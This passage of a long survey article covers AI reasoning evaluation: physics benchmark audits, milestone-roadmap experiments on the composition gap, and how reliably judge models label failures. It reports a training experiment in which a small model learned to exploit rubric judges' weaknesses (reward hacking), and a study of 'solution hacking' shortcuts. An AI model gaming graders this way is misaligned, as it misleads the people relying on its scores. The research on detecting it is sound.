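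The six benchmark teams do not appear to have published a direct reply. The nearest thing is CritPt v2, a revised set of 70 problems from the CritPt team. According to Artificial Analysis, models taking the new version can run code in an offline environment. The revision doesn't show that the team accepts the auditors' corrections or their estimate of 87.5%. Artificial Analysis still publishes scores on the original problems, so Fable 5.2's 35.7% there doesn't measure the share of well-posed problems that the model can solve.

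The high corrected scores for university-level physics match results outside the audit. On *Physics* (2025), another benchmark of university problems, GPT-6 Astra has a strict accuracy of 90.4%, and the small open model Qwen3.5-9B has 75.1%.

### The 45 questions GPT-5.6 Sol still missed

On 45 of the 462 questions in the corrected sets, GPT-5.6 Sol gave fewer than two accepted answers in four attempts. Nineteen of these are from HLE-Physics. Ansari and colleagues describe three recurring faults but do not count how often each occurred.

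The model sometimes answered a slightly different question. One problem was to add the symmetry factors of three diagrams in quantum field theory, which are 48, 16 and 128. In all four attempts the model found these numbers but added their reciprocals, giving 35/384 instead of 192. Physicists normally divide by symmetry factors, so the model may have followed the usual calculation instead of the instruction. In a problem about light passing through two slits, it used the one wavelength the question excluded. GPT-5.5 often made a similar mistake in university proofs.

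Other answers held for only some of the allowed cases. A CMT-Benchmark question concerns superconductivity in a material where electrons hop between sites at a rate t, which may be zero. The material cannot superconduct without hopping, but in all four attempts the model accepted the claim that it does. In a CritPt problem about forces between particles in a beam of light, the model ignored the complex phase of certain parameters, which can reverse the sign of the result.

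The model also applied correct rules where they did not hold. When a projectile explodes in flight, the centre of mass of its fragments continues along the original path until a fragment hits the ground. In all four attempts at one problem, the model applied this rule to the fragments' landing points. If the fragments land at different times, those points do not describe the system at any single moment, so the argument starts from a wrong premise.

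These faults all score zero, but they need different fixes. A user could probably correct the sum of symmetry factors by pointing to the wording of the question, while the projectile problem needs a new argument.

### Fifty unpublished calculations

New problems with carefully checked answers should produce high scores if faulty benchmarks had hidden the models' ability. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) assembled such a set in October for *TheoPhysEval*. Physicists contributed 50 unpublished problems that apply known techniques to new cases and do not require a breakthrough. A world expert could typically solve each one in about a day or less.

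Every answer is a hard-to-guess number or short list of values. Because formulas are difficult to compare, Chandra and colleagues supplied values for the physical quantities and asked for the numerical result. Under that rule, P/(3√6) and √6P/18 would both become 0.136P. Each agent attempted the problems once with web search and once without.

| Agent | Correct with web search | Correct without web search |
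|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems, for a 95% interval of roughly 90% to nearly 100%, at a cost of about $2.33 per problem. The only problem it failed asks for the differential equation behind a given curve, and no other agent solved it either. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the solution involves some wordplay on the question's terms.

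Chandra and colleagues initially marked GPT-6 Astra wrong on several other problems, then went back to the experts, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. The model's answers matched the corrected solutions, so its score would have been lower under the first answer key. In the Yale-led team's terms, these were benchmark errors, and Chandra and colleagues caught them before publishing a score. They also found two questions that left a convention unspecified, much like CritPt's honeycomb problem, and accepted each convention that the agents had used.

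This check also started from the model's apparent failures, but undetected errors are less likely where the model's answer matched the expert's. If the two independently reach the same unusual number, both are probably right. This argument is weaker where the expert had used AI to solve the problem, as some did.

GPT-6 Astra's score can't be compared directly with GPT-5's 5.7% on CritPt, because the models are a year apart and the problems differ. Chandra and colleagues judge their problems to be more advanced on average than CritPt's, but this is an impression from reading them. They also kept problems that AI could solve, because they wanted a representative set rather than the hardest possible one.

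The weaker agents made some of the same errors as GPT-5.6 Sol. One problem requires adapting a published calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four. Gemini and GLM found the paper and used its five-dimensional formulas unchanged. GLM also made a sign error early in a group of linked problems, and the error carried into later ones. That is largely why GLM scored lower with web search than without it.

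Both teams distinguish solving a given problem from doing research. A physicist first has to decide what is worth calculating and turn it into a definite question, and TheoPhysEval tests only the work that follows. Chandra and colleagues find that agents rarely switch to a simpler but still interesting problem when the original proves too hard. Ansari and colleagues gave several open problems in theoretical physics to agents similar to those that had succeeded on open mathematical conjectures, and the agents did not fully solve any of the physics problems.

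## Experiments that give the model its missing steps

GPT-5.6 Sol applied the centre-of-mass rule to fragments that landed at different times. A physicist could find the faulty line in its answer, but it is harder to tell what would have led the model to the right answer. A reminder about the landing times might have been enough, or the model might have made another mistake later anyway. An experimenter can test this by giving the model the correct intermediate result and checking whether its final answer becomes right.

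Researchers often infer the cause of a failure without testing it by giving the model the missing steps. *IndustryCode* (2026), a benchmark of industrial programming, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 68.1% of sub-problems but only 42.5% of full problems, and attributes the gap mainly to weak planning, loss of context and poor recovery from errors. But if a model had an independent 68.1% chance of solving each sub-problem, it would solve both parts of a two-part problem only 46% of the time. Independent errors on sub-problems could therefore produce most of the gap.

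Correcting the first error is often not enough either. In *InT* (2026), a small model continued 334 failed solutions from either the original wrong step or a corrected one. It reached the right answer at least once on 29 problems with the wrong step and on 80 with the correction. The wrong step mattered, but most of the problems had other obstacles too.

*CausalFlow* (2026) applies the same idea to AI agents, changing one step and rerunning the task. For web-browsing tasks, it uses a language model to predict whether the change would have worked instead of rerunning the task, so those diagnoses remain untested.

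### Roadmaps and milestones

*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment of this kind on competition mathematics. GPT-5.4 Thinking, the "teacher", read each problem and its reference solution and wrote a list of milestones, called a roadmap. A milestone is an intermediate result with its own checkable answer, which a model can work out without doing the other milestones first. The team withheld the last step, which combines the milestones, because its answer is essentially the final answer.

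Each model attempted the whole problem with no help, with the roadmap, and with the roadmap plus the correct milestone answers. It also attempted each milestone on its own. In each case it had eight attempts, and one correct attempt counted as success.

One problem in the paper concerns Josef, who travels 60 km home in an hour and a half, first by train at 50 km/h and then by bike. The distance he cycles, v km, and his cycling speed, r km/h, are whole numbers. The task is to find how long he cycles. The roadmap has four milestones.

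1. Write an equation for the travel time: (60 − v)/50 + v/r = 3/2.
2. Rewrite it as a product: (50 − r)(v + 15) = 750.
3. List the possible pairs (v, r).
4. State the cycling times: 30, 36 or 60 minutes.

The second milestone contains the main idea. Because v + 15 must divide 750 and v lies between 0 and 60, the only pairs are (10, 20), (15, 25) and (35, 35), which give the three times.

Wang and colleagues present this roadmap as an example of what to avoid, and none of their main results use it. They gave it to MilestoneRL-2K, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had trained partly on milestones. The model failed every attempt until it received the milestone answers, then got two of eight right. But the fourth milestone's answer is the solution, so the model could have copied it. The answer supplied for the third milestone also wrongly included (35, 15) and (60, 10), which do not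 satisfy the equation.

### Which kind of help worked

Any extra instructions might improve an answer by making the model work more carefully, so the team included three controls: a roadmap from another problem, general advice to divide the problem into steps, and the correct roadmap with wrong milestone answers. The table shows how many of the 354 problems MilestoneRL-2K solved in each condition.

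| Help | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 96 |
| Roadmap from another problem | 78 |
| General advice | 96 |
| Correct roadmap | 123 |
| Correct roadmap, wrong answers | 119 |
| Correct roadmap, correct answers | 140 |

Only a roadmap for the right problem helped, and all six models in the study solved 22 to 42 more problems with it. The milestone answers mattered less. DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 169 problems with the roadmap alone, 163 with the correct answers added and 160 with wrong ones.

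The roadmap also helped on problems from the AIME, an American contest for school students. Of 38 problems that Qwen3-8B had failed in four unaided attempts, it solved 17 with the right roadmap, five with another problem's roadmap and five with general advice. But besides organising the work, a roadmap can give away the decisive idea, as the instruction to rewrite Josef's equation as a product does. ACADREASON's hints about method could likewise give away part of an answer.

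### The composition gap

According to *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025), Press and colleagues documented a "compositionality gap" in GPT-3 models in 2022. The models could answer each half of a two-step question but not the whole question. Wang and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which a problem falls in a model's composition gap if the model solves every milestone separately but never solves the whole problem, even when given the roadmap and all the milestone answers.

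| Model | Parameters | All milestones solved separately | Whole problem solved unaided | Composition gap | Gap without flagged grading errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 8 billion | 86% | 21% | 48% | 37% |
| OutcomeRL-2K | 8 billion | 84% | 30% | 44% | 33% |
| MilestoneRL-2K | 8 billion | 89% | 27% | 47% | 36% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 billion | 86% | 45% | 33% | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 76% | 15% | 48% | 37% |
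| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 75% | 40% | 35% | 25% |

OutcomeRL-2K is a Qwen model that the team trained only on whole problems. The model gpt-oss-20b solved every milestone on 306 problems. It solved 141 of those problems unaided, 33 more with the roadmap and 14 more with the milestone answers. The remaining 118, a third of the full set, are its composition gap.

Sampling partly explains the difference between the third and fourth columns. A model can solve one milestone in one attempt and another in a different attempt, but to solve the whole problem it must get everything right in a single attempt. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* derives the size of this effect. With two independent steps, a 50% chance on each and two attempts, a model solves each step at least once 56% of the time, but solves both in the same attempt only 44% of the time. Sampling doesn't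 explain failures in which the model already had the milestone answers.

The team also made a large gap likely by selecting problems that Qwen3-8B-Base had failed in eight unaided attempts but whose milestones it had solved. The percentages therefore describe this set, not competition problems in general. Only one of the 38 AIME problems fell in Qwen3-8B's composition gap, because the model rarely solved every milestone. The AIME roadmaps averaged 5.2 milestones, compared with 2.2 in the main set.

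A finer roadmap can move a problem out of the composition gap without any change in the model. Another teacher, Inkling, wrote roadmaps with about seven milestones for 39 of the problems. Twelve of those problems had been in gpt-oss-20b's gap, and none stayed there. The model still failed 11 of the 12 with every kind of help, but it now also failed at least one milestone in each, so those 11 counted as a lack of ability instead.

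### The judge accepted unfinished work and the program rejected correct answers

A program marked every answer by checking whether the final expression was mathematically equal to the reference answer. The team preferred this to a judge model, which might be too lenient, and then compared the two methods on 997 responses. GPT-5.5, as judge, accepted 127 responses that the program rejected, and rejected one that the program accepted.

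One author examined 40 of the 127 responses without seeing either verdict. Six broke off too early to assess. Of the other 34, 18 were correct answers in a form that the program could not match, and six had faulty reference answers. GPT-5.5 was wrong about the remaining ten, including eight that it credited even though they stopped partway through the reasoning without a final answer. From this sample, the team estimates that the program or the reference answer was at fault for about 8.7% of all 997 responses.

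In all eight attempts at one problem, Qwen3-8B gave the correct maximum, 3√2/4, and then the correct points where it occurs. The grading program read only the last boxed answer, so it scored all eight attempts as failures.

Errors like this make the composition gap too large when they affect the whole problem and too small when they affect a milestone, because a model marked wrong on any milestone no longer counts as having solved every step. The overestimate is probably the larger effect here, since the teacher wrote milestone answers in formats the program could read, while the final answers came from a public collection with irregular formatting.

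A lenient judge would narrow the gap between milestone scores and whole-problem scores when it passed unfinished solutions to whole problems, and widen it when it passed unfinished milestones. It could also make a roadmap look more useful than it is if models that receive one write longer partial solutions.

To correct the gap, the team had GPT-5.5 review the problems in it. GPT-5.5 flagged 22% to 29% of each model's cases as grading or format errors, and removing them lowers the gap from 33–48% to 24–37%. This correction is rough. Two of the authors had also reviewed 74 problems, and GPT-5.5 agreed with them on 51. It flagged only six of the 20 they had classed as grading errors.

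### Missing steps in the roadmap, and failures to join them

The two authors examined 100 problems that MilestoneRL-2K failed with every kind of help. They concluded that the roadmap lacked a necessary step in 50 cases, so even a model with all the milestone answers could not have derived the solution from them. They attributed 26 cases to faulty grading or reference answers, 18 to a real failure to combine the steps, and six to other causes.

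If those 100 problems are typical, failures to combine steps account for about 34 of the full 354, or 10%, far below the model's composition gap of 47%. The true share could be higher, because the authors initially disagreed on 33 problems and eventually attributed all of them to other causes. It could also be lower, because when MilestoneRL-2K tried the 18 problems again, it solved 11 of them at least once, some without help.

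The team later gave the same 18 problems, with all the milestone answers, to two other models. Qwen3-8B solved 16 at least once, and gpt-oss-20b solved all 18. Five of the problems had faulty reference answers, and one of the two that Qwen3-8B never solved also had wrong milestone answers.

That leaves one clear case, a problem about finding an area. Qwen3-8B solved both milestones in all eight attempts, but when it was given their answers and tried the whole problem, it answered 5 or 65/4 every time. The correct area is 19/4, which gpt-oss-20b found in six of eight attempts from the same information. This shows that a model can fail to combine steps it can solve separately, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often that happens.

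A small programming test supports the view that incomplete roadmaps cause many of the failures. Here the milestones were helper functions, and the team accepted a roadmap only if the teacher's functions combined into a working program. Qwen3-8B succeeded in 6.5% of attempts with no help, 41.2% with the plan and 88.8% with the finished functions. With the functions, it solved each of the ten problems at least once, so none fell in the composition gap.

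### Other explanations for the failures

The roadmaps helped every model, so models do have difficulty choosing the right steps. In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026), a reasoning model briefly took over from a weaker one at selected points. Planning words made up 1.9% of the weaker model's output but 33.3% of what the reasoning model replaced. Even with a correct plan, however, models answered at most about 49% of questions correctly in *SciTaRC* (2026), which uses questions about tables in scientific papers.

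The roadmaps averaged only 2.2 milestones, so loss of information over a long chain is a less likely cause of the composition gap. Length alone also seems to be a smaller obstacle than it once was. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), most of the 16 open-weight models tested had perfect or near-perfect accuracy on chains of simple if-then rules through 64 steps.

Models do much worse when they also have to search for the relevant facts. *Reasoning Models Lose their Way with Long Deduction* (Alnegheimish, Ilieva and Kim) found that eight reasoning models' scores fell to chance as deductions grew deeper. The hardest problems required 22 levels of reasoning over 62,000 tokens of text. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had found a similar abrupt drop when earlier models had to look many steps ahead to choose a path through a network.

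Answers that leak from the milestones can't create a composition gap, because they make the whole problem easier. In 16 of the 354 problems, a milestone had the same answer as the whole problem, but these overlaps account for only five successes across all six models. Leaks are a bigger problem when researchers measure how much help improves results. In an early attempt to repair faulty roadmaps, all 47 new versions included the final answer as a milestone, and MilestoneRL-2K solved 34 of those problems only with help. With roadmaps that passed a check for such leaks, it solved only 10 of 45 problems that way. Most of the 34 successes required only the list of steps, so the wording of the milestones may have revealed as much as their answers did.

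### No test yet on the strongest models

Nobody appears to have repeated the milestone experiment on the strongest models of late 2026. All six models in the study are open-weight, and the largest, DeepSeek-V3.1, dates from 2025. The experiment would also need harder problems, because even gpt-oss-20b failed only five of the 500 competition problems in MATH500 when it had four attempts at each.

In other tests, newer models do succeed more often on single steps than on full problems. Xie, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *ProofGap*, divided textbook exercises in mathematical analysis into single proof steps and had models prove them in Lean. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 each proved 87.9% of the steps but only 21.4% and 13.9% of the full exercises, respectively. With the benchmark's average of 8.7 steps per exercise, the p^n formula predicts 33% for full exercises. The shortfall may be because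 the models had to devise the steps for a full exercise themselves, but the exercises in this comparison may also have been longer than average. Xie and colleagues tested only one step from each exercise, so they can't say how often a model could prove every step of an exercise it failed.

In *CodeWalk* (2026), models work out how the running time of a chain of programs grows with the size of the input. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 68.8% with one program to 35.0% with ten. *CodeWalk* attributes the decline to mistakes about the size of one program's output, which carry forward into the calculation for every later program. Giving Sol the correct output size after each program would test that explanation.

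## Whether judges can tell what went wrong in a reasoning chain

In most studies of reasoning failures, a person or a judge model reads each failed reasoning chain and names the failure mode, and the study reports how common each mode is. These studies do not test their explanations by giving the model the missing step. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) compared a judge model's labels with people's. The judge and the people agreed almost perfectly on which answers were wrong, but hardly better than chance on whether the wrong ones had a particular fault.

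### One inspector and four labels

Beesetty gave twelve models 22 school-level word problems, each in nine of eleven languages. Of the 2,316 responses analysed, 1,546 had a wrong answer. One model, Claude Sonnet 5, inspected them all, using the question, the reference answer and the full response. For each of the first three failure modes below, it had to quote evidence or write "none".

| Failure mode | Definition |
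|---|---|
| Compositional collapse | The model notices a necessary part of the problem, then drops it or misuses it |
| Reasoning drift | The early steps are right, but a later step introduces an error that spreads |
| Format instability | The response breaks a required layout |
| Mismodelling | The answer is wrong, but the inspector found none of the other three |

The first two definitions overlap. In an invented example, a farmer collects 40 eggs, breaks five and sells the rest for $1 each. A model writes that five eggs are broken, then multiplies 40 by $1. This is compositional collapse, because the model stated that five eggs were broken but left that out of the calculation. It is also reasoning drift, because the early steps were right and a later one made the answer wrong.

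Sonnet 5 found evidence of only collapse in about 26% of the failures, only drift in about 15%, more than one failure mode in 50.1%, and none in about 9%. Where it found more than one, they were nearly always collapse and drift. To give each failure a single label, a program tested for the failure modes in a fixed order and kept the first match. Collapse therefore accounted for between 26.4% and 76.4% of failures, depending on the order. Testing for drift before collapse changed the most common failure mode for eleven of the twelve models.

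Other error counts could have the same problem. Kong and colleagues gave each failed university proof one label when they compared GPT-5.5 with a weaker model, but a circular proof can also contain an unjustified leap. Beesetty recommends reporting how many failures contain each fault, even if the percentages add up to more than 100. That removes the effect of the order, but the labels may still be wrong.

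### Agreement on the answer and disagreement on the cause

Native speakers of the eleven languages reviewed 179 of the responses without seeing Sonnet 5's verdicts. They judged 142 answers wrong and, for each one, said whether the model had noticed a key detail and then dropped or misused it.

| | Speaker found collapse | Speaker found no collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 found collapse | 38 | 56 |
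| Sonnet 5 found no collapse | 14 | 34 |

Sonnet 5 and the speakers agreed on 38 + 34 = 72 of the 142, or 50.7%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so Beesetty uses Cohen's kappa, which corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Sonnet 5 found collapse in 66.2% of these responses and the speakers in 36.6%. If their judgements were unrelated, both would find it in 0.662 × 0.366 = 24.2% of cases and neither would in 0.338 × 0.634 = 21.4%, for an expected agreement of 45.7%. This gives

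κ = (0.507 − 0.457) / (1 − 0.457) = 0.09.

On whether the answer was right, kappa was 0.93.

Beesetty had a second native speaker of each language label the same 142 responses, to check whether the figure was so low because collapse is too vague a category to apply consistently. The two sets of speakers reached a kappa of 0.66 on the 121 responses where both gave a definite answer, so people could apply the category fairly consistently. Neither set agreed with Sonnet 5 much better than chance.

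Most of the disagreement came from Sonnet 5's instructions. When Beesetty gave it the instructions written for the human reviewers, its kappa with the second set of speakers rose from 0.15 to 0.64 on the same 106 responses. Under the original instructions, Sonnet 5 had to look for every failure mode in every response and count details that a model had "noticed or invented". With the reviewers' instructions, it answered one yes-or-no question, counted only details the model had noticed, and had an example to follow. Beesetty changed all of this at once, so we don't know which difference mattered most. The shared example may also have led Sonnet 5 and the reviewers to the same narrow reading of the category, so they could agree without having found the real cause.

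### A missing clause that looked like a reasoning failure

Some of the disagreement came from a faulty question. The task is to find what percentage of a group of puppies have spots. In the English version, all 702 of Ibrahim's puppies do, but the Bengali and Chinese translations omit this. The reference answer is 801/900, or 89%, but the translated text supports only 99/900, or 11%.

Models that gave 11% as their answer had solved the problem they were given. Sonnet 5 still labeled 27 of the 32 responses to the two faulty translations as collapse, while the two sets of speakers applied that label to four and eight. Across the whole sample, Sonnet 5 used the label 1.81 times as often as the first set of speakers. Excluding both versions of the puppy problem in every language lowered the ratio to 1.17 but raised kappa only to 0.18. The faulty question therefore explains much of Sonnet 5's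 extra use of the label, but little of the disagreement over individual responses.

This evidence covers school arithmetic and one category that Beesetty defined. Low agreement on individual responses doesn't prove that comparisons between models are wrong, since errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the totals.

Other labels are more reliable. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o labelled 15,282 reasoning chains for behaviours such as self-correction and failures such as a "lucky guess". On a sample of mathematics problems, its average kappa with three other judge models was between 0.46 and 0.56. When the team checked six of the behaviour labels by hand on 120 chains, kappa was 0.90. A reader can see whether a model expressed doubt or revised a step. The hand check did not cover failures such as a lucky guess, which require judging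 whether the reasoning supports the answer.

### Pooling the verdicts of several judges

Beesetty's inspector chose from a fixed list of faults. In *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a team at Amazon instead had several models describe the faults in their own words, and sorted them into categories afterwards. The team first divides a reasoning chain into numbered steps. Each model on the jury reads the chain independently and lists the faulty steps, with an explanation, a severity rating and a quotation for each. In one version, another model then merges the lists. In the other, the jurors debate their findings under a moderator that sees the discussion but not the problem or the reasoning chain.

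Wang and colleagues tested the jury on Hard2Verify, a set of 200 solutions to difficult competition problems in which people had marked the faulty steps. Their main score is the harmonic mean of the share of faulty steps that a judge catches and the share of sound steps that it accepts, so it is low if either share is low. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 62.5% of the faulty steps and scored 73.7, which implies that it accepted about 90% of the sound ones.

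Three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b scored 82.3 after a debate, though none scored above 70 alone. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 on its own. This jury cost $12.35 for the whole set, compared with $79.13 for Opus 4.6.

The gain came mostly from having more jurors. A majority vote caught only 38% to 63% of the faulty steps, because jurors seldom flagged exactly the same ones. Counting a step as faulty if any juror flagged it worked much better, and debate improved on that in only four of six juries. On DeltaBench, which has longer chains from several subjects, the three copies scored 61.5 after a debate, so finding the faulty step is still far from solved.

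These tests check the location of an error but not the jury's explanation of it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not validated the explanations, the severity ratings, or the categories they derived from them. Those categories came from the faults a jury found in three models' solutions to a 2026 school mathematics contest, and the team notes that another run could produce different categories.

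The team then used the categories to profile a fourth model, Nemotron 3 Super. One of its most common faults was continuing to reason from a false premise without correcting it. The jury rated most of these steps "fatal", but its instructions reserve that rating for errors that would teach a model a false general rule. An arithmetic slip is "major" at most, even though it can make the final answer wrong. The number of fatal errors therefore doesn't show how many errors made an answer wrong.

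A second experiment gives indirect evidence that the explanations are useful. Nemotron 3 Super retried 877 solutions in which the jury had found a fault. It got 71.2% right when given only the locations of the faulty steps, and 76.2% when also given the explanations and severity ratings. But the jurors were told to include the correct value or reasoning in each explanation, so some of the gain may come from explanations that gave away intermediate results, as some of the milestone roadmaps did.

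The jury found faults in 372 of the 384 solutions with wrong answers, but also in 505 of the 1,536 with right ones. Some of those 505 were probably false alarms. In others, the model may have reached the right answer through bad reasoning.

### Full marks for flawed reasoning

Judges often miss bad reasoning when the answer is right. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, took correct solutions to school and competition mathematics problems and introduced one of four flaws without changing the final answer. They removed a premise from the question, shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step, or replaced the argument with a circular one. Nine models then graded the solutions from 0 to 3, with instructions and examples showing that such flaws should lower the score.

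| Grader | Flawed solutions given full marks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.6% |
| Human participants | 25.5% |
| GPT-5 | 48.4% |
| o1 | 74.8% |

Each of the nine models could solve at least 94.7% of the problems itself. The models also graded well when the reasoning and the answer were both right or both wrong. The human figure is not directly comparable with the models' because the participants were 195 American adults recruited online, not mathematicians, and they graded only the easier school problems.

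Models generally noticed circular arguments but did badly when a step was missing. People did little better than chance at spotting missing steps. A reader may fill in a missing step in a school problem without noticing. Some of the full marks may also reflect disagreement about how much a solution has to spell out.

One of the circular solutions shows how hard it can be to draw that line. In the problem, Jeff has 60 toy vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks, and the task is to find the number of trucks. The solution cites an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and declares that the answer must be 20. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited it with the reasoning t + 2t = 60, although that equation isn't in the solution. Sun and colleagues count this grade as a mistake. But the solution does mention that 20 and its double add up to 60, so a lenient teacher might have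 given it some credit too.

To test whether the right answer had influenced the verdicts, Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that four open models had accepted and added 1 to the final answer. The models then rejected between 50.5% and 87.3% of them, although the reasoning was unchanged. But a solution with a wrong answer should be rejected anyway. The team then kept the original text and replaced only the model's internal representation of the answer with one from the altered version. This reversed between 52% and 86% of the verdicts, which is stronger evidence that a right answer makes these models overlook bad reasoning.

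### When a shortcut is illegitimate

A model can also reach the right answer by a method that avoids the reasoning the problem was meant to test. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) calls this "solution hacking" and uses three questions to identify it.

- Does the shortcut replace an essential step that the problem is meant to test?
- Does it bypass the intended kind of reasoning, instead of being another valid way to do it?
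- Does the solution fail to establish the answer, showing only that a guess fits some of the conditions?

The same technique can be legitimate in one solution and not in another. Checking cases proves a result only if the model checks every possible case rather than stopping at the first one that fits. A model may cite an established theorem, but not assert as "known" the formula it was supposed to derive.

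A panel of three judge models applied these criteria without seeing the reference answers.

| Problems | Shortcuts, all models tested | Shortcuts, strongest current models |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook problems | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Contest problems | 28.3% | 16.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 37.4% | 26.3% |

Only strong models attempted the textbook problems, so the second column gives the fairer comparison. The percentages include solutions with wrong answers, even though the study's definition of solution hacking requires a correct answer. Among answers marked correct on the two harder sets, GPT-4.1 had the largest share of shortcuts, at 44.1%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the smallest, at 8.2%. Gemini had an advantage because it was on the panel and no model judged its own work. Only two judges reviewed its solutions, and both had to object, whereas for most models two objections out of three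 were enough.

As a check, doctoral-level experts labelled 300 solutions, one expert per solution. The panel agreed with the experts on 75.4% of the solutions. It missed 39% of the shortcuts the experts identified and wrongly flagged 17% of the legitimate solutions. The published counts imply a kappa of about 0.45.

Ren and colleagues' percentages are not necessarily lower bounds. They describe them that way because the panel missed more shortcuts than it wrongly flagged, but whether the panel undercounts depends on how common shortcuts are. With these error rates, it would flag about 21% of solutions if 10% contained a shortcut. It would undercount only if the true share were above roughly 30%. The error rates can't be the same everywhere, since the panel flagged only 2.2% of the textbook solutions, so the true percentages could be higher or lower than the published ones.

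The study's main mathematical example also shows that judging a model's reasoning depends heavily on what the problem was meant to test. A model had to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root to estimate their size, tested nearby numbers for primality and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as an illegitimate numerical search. But every whole number above 1 has only one prime factorisation, so the matching product proves that the answer is right and not a guess, although the model may have avoided the intended number theory.

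Better evidence for the concern about shortcuts comes from a test in which Ren and colleagues told models to avoid them and allowed them to decline a problem. Accuracy on hard questions fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, but the share of answers that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. The models declined up to 22.5% of the questions, which suggests that they could not derive many of the answers they had previously got right by shortcuts.

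### Three ways judges accept an unmet requirement

Many of the judge models on QEDBench were too lenient with whole proofs, and judges can make the same mistake with single rubric items. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) calls this over-acceptance and the opposite mistake over-rejection. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) sorts 53,447 cases of over-acceptance into three kinds. The examples in the table are invented.

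| Why the judge accepted the item | Example | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| The answer meets only part of the requirement | The item asks for a drug's dose and its main side effect, and the answer gives only the dose | 36.0% |
| The answer implies the claim without making it | The item requires a warning that the drug is unsafe in pregnancy, and the answer tells pregnant patients to ask a doctor | 34.6% |
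| The judge takes a related idea for the required one | The item asks how common a side effect is, and the answer describes how severe it is | 29.4% |

These cases come from an experiment in which a small model learned to write medical and scientific answers that scored well with a judge. The judge was GPT-4o-mini in some training runs and gpt-oss-120b in others. An acceptance counted as wrong if GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected the item. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many wrong acceptances as gpt-oss-120b, but the three shares were nearly the same for both. The writing model had learned to exploit the judges' weaknesses, so ordinary benchmark answers might produce a different mix.

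The shares also depend on a judge model's account of what went wrong, because the team derived the categories from explanations that GPT-5.4 wrote. Beesetty's results are a reason for caution, especially since the categories can overlap. For example, an answer that only hints at half of a requirement could fit either of the first two categories.

On answers written before the training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted 10.3% of all medical rubric items and 19.8% of all scientific ones, measured against the majority verdict of the three stronger models. GPT-5 wrongly accepted 4.4% and 4.1%.

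Newer judges make similar mistakes. In one example from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), the rubric required a coding agent to merge similar tests into reusable ones. GPT-5.4 accepted the work because the agent had merged some tests, although others were still repetitive. In another, the rubric required output in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro accepted English because the user's request was in English.

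When a judge accepts items that an answer doesn't meet, partial credit rises for all incomplete answers, but the strict pass rate rises mainly because of answers that were one item short. If the judge accepts each unmet item independently with probability 0.2, an answer that misses one item passes 20% of the time, one that misses two passes 4% of the time, and one that misses three passes less than 1% of the time. Since over-acceptance raises the pass rate, it can't explain a rate near zero, but over-rejection can.

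### Consistent judges can share the same errors

Grading may be easier than these studies suggest. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) used 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. Two cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, wrote answers and graded them at three levels of reasoning effort. Differences between the answers accounted for 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between the judges for only 0.2%. The more expensive GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 gave nearly the same scores.

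Most of this consistency came from giving the judges the official answer. Lin measured consistency with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if the score depends only on the answer being graded and 0 if it depends only on who graded it. On twelve of the questions, the correlation was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 when the judges had the official answer but no detailed criteria. Without the official answer, it fell to 0.628, and the scores rose by 7.4 points out of 100.

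The judges' consistency doesn't show that they are accurate. No person marked these answers, and Lin acknowledges that the results don't show whether the judges would agree with a human examiner. The judges gave every blank answer zero and gave the official answers 99% of full marks on average, so they at least got the two extremes right, but most disputes about expert work concern answers in between.

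Judges can also agree because they make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 cases in which one automated judge was confident and wrong. Three language models graded the same cases and repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, when about 121 repeats were expected. In Beesetty's study, DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached a kappa of 0.33 with Sonnet 5 on the cause of failure but no more than 0.09 with either set of speakers. Using DeepSeek-V4-Pro to check Sonnet 5's labels would have made them seem more reliable than they were.

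A reference answer can also be wrong, as the physics audits showed, and even a correct one does not show why an answer failed. Sonnet 5 had the reference answer for every problem in Beesetty's study, which probably helped it recognise wrong answers, but it still disagreed with people about what had gone wrong.

### What a reasoning chain may leave out

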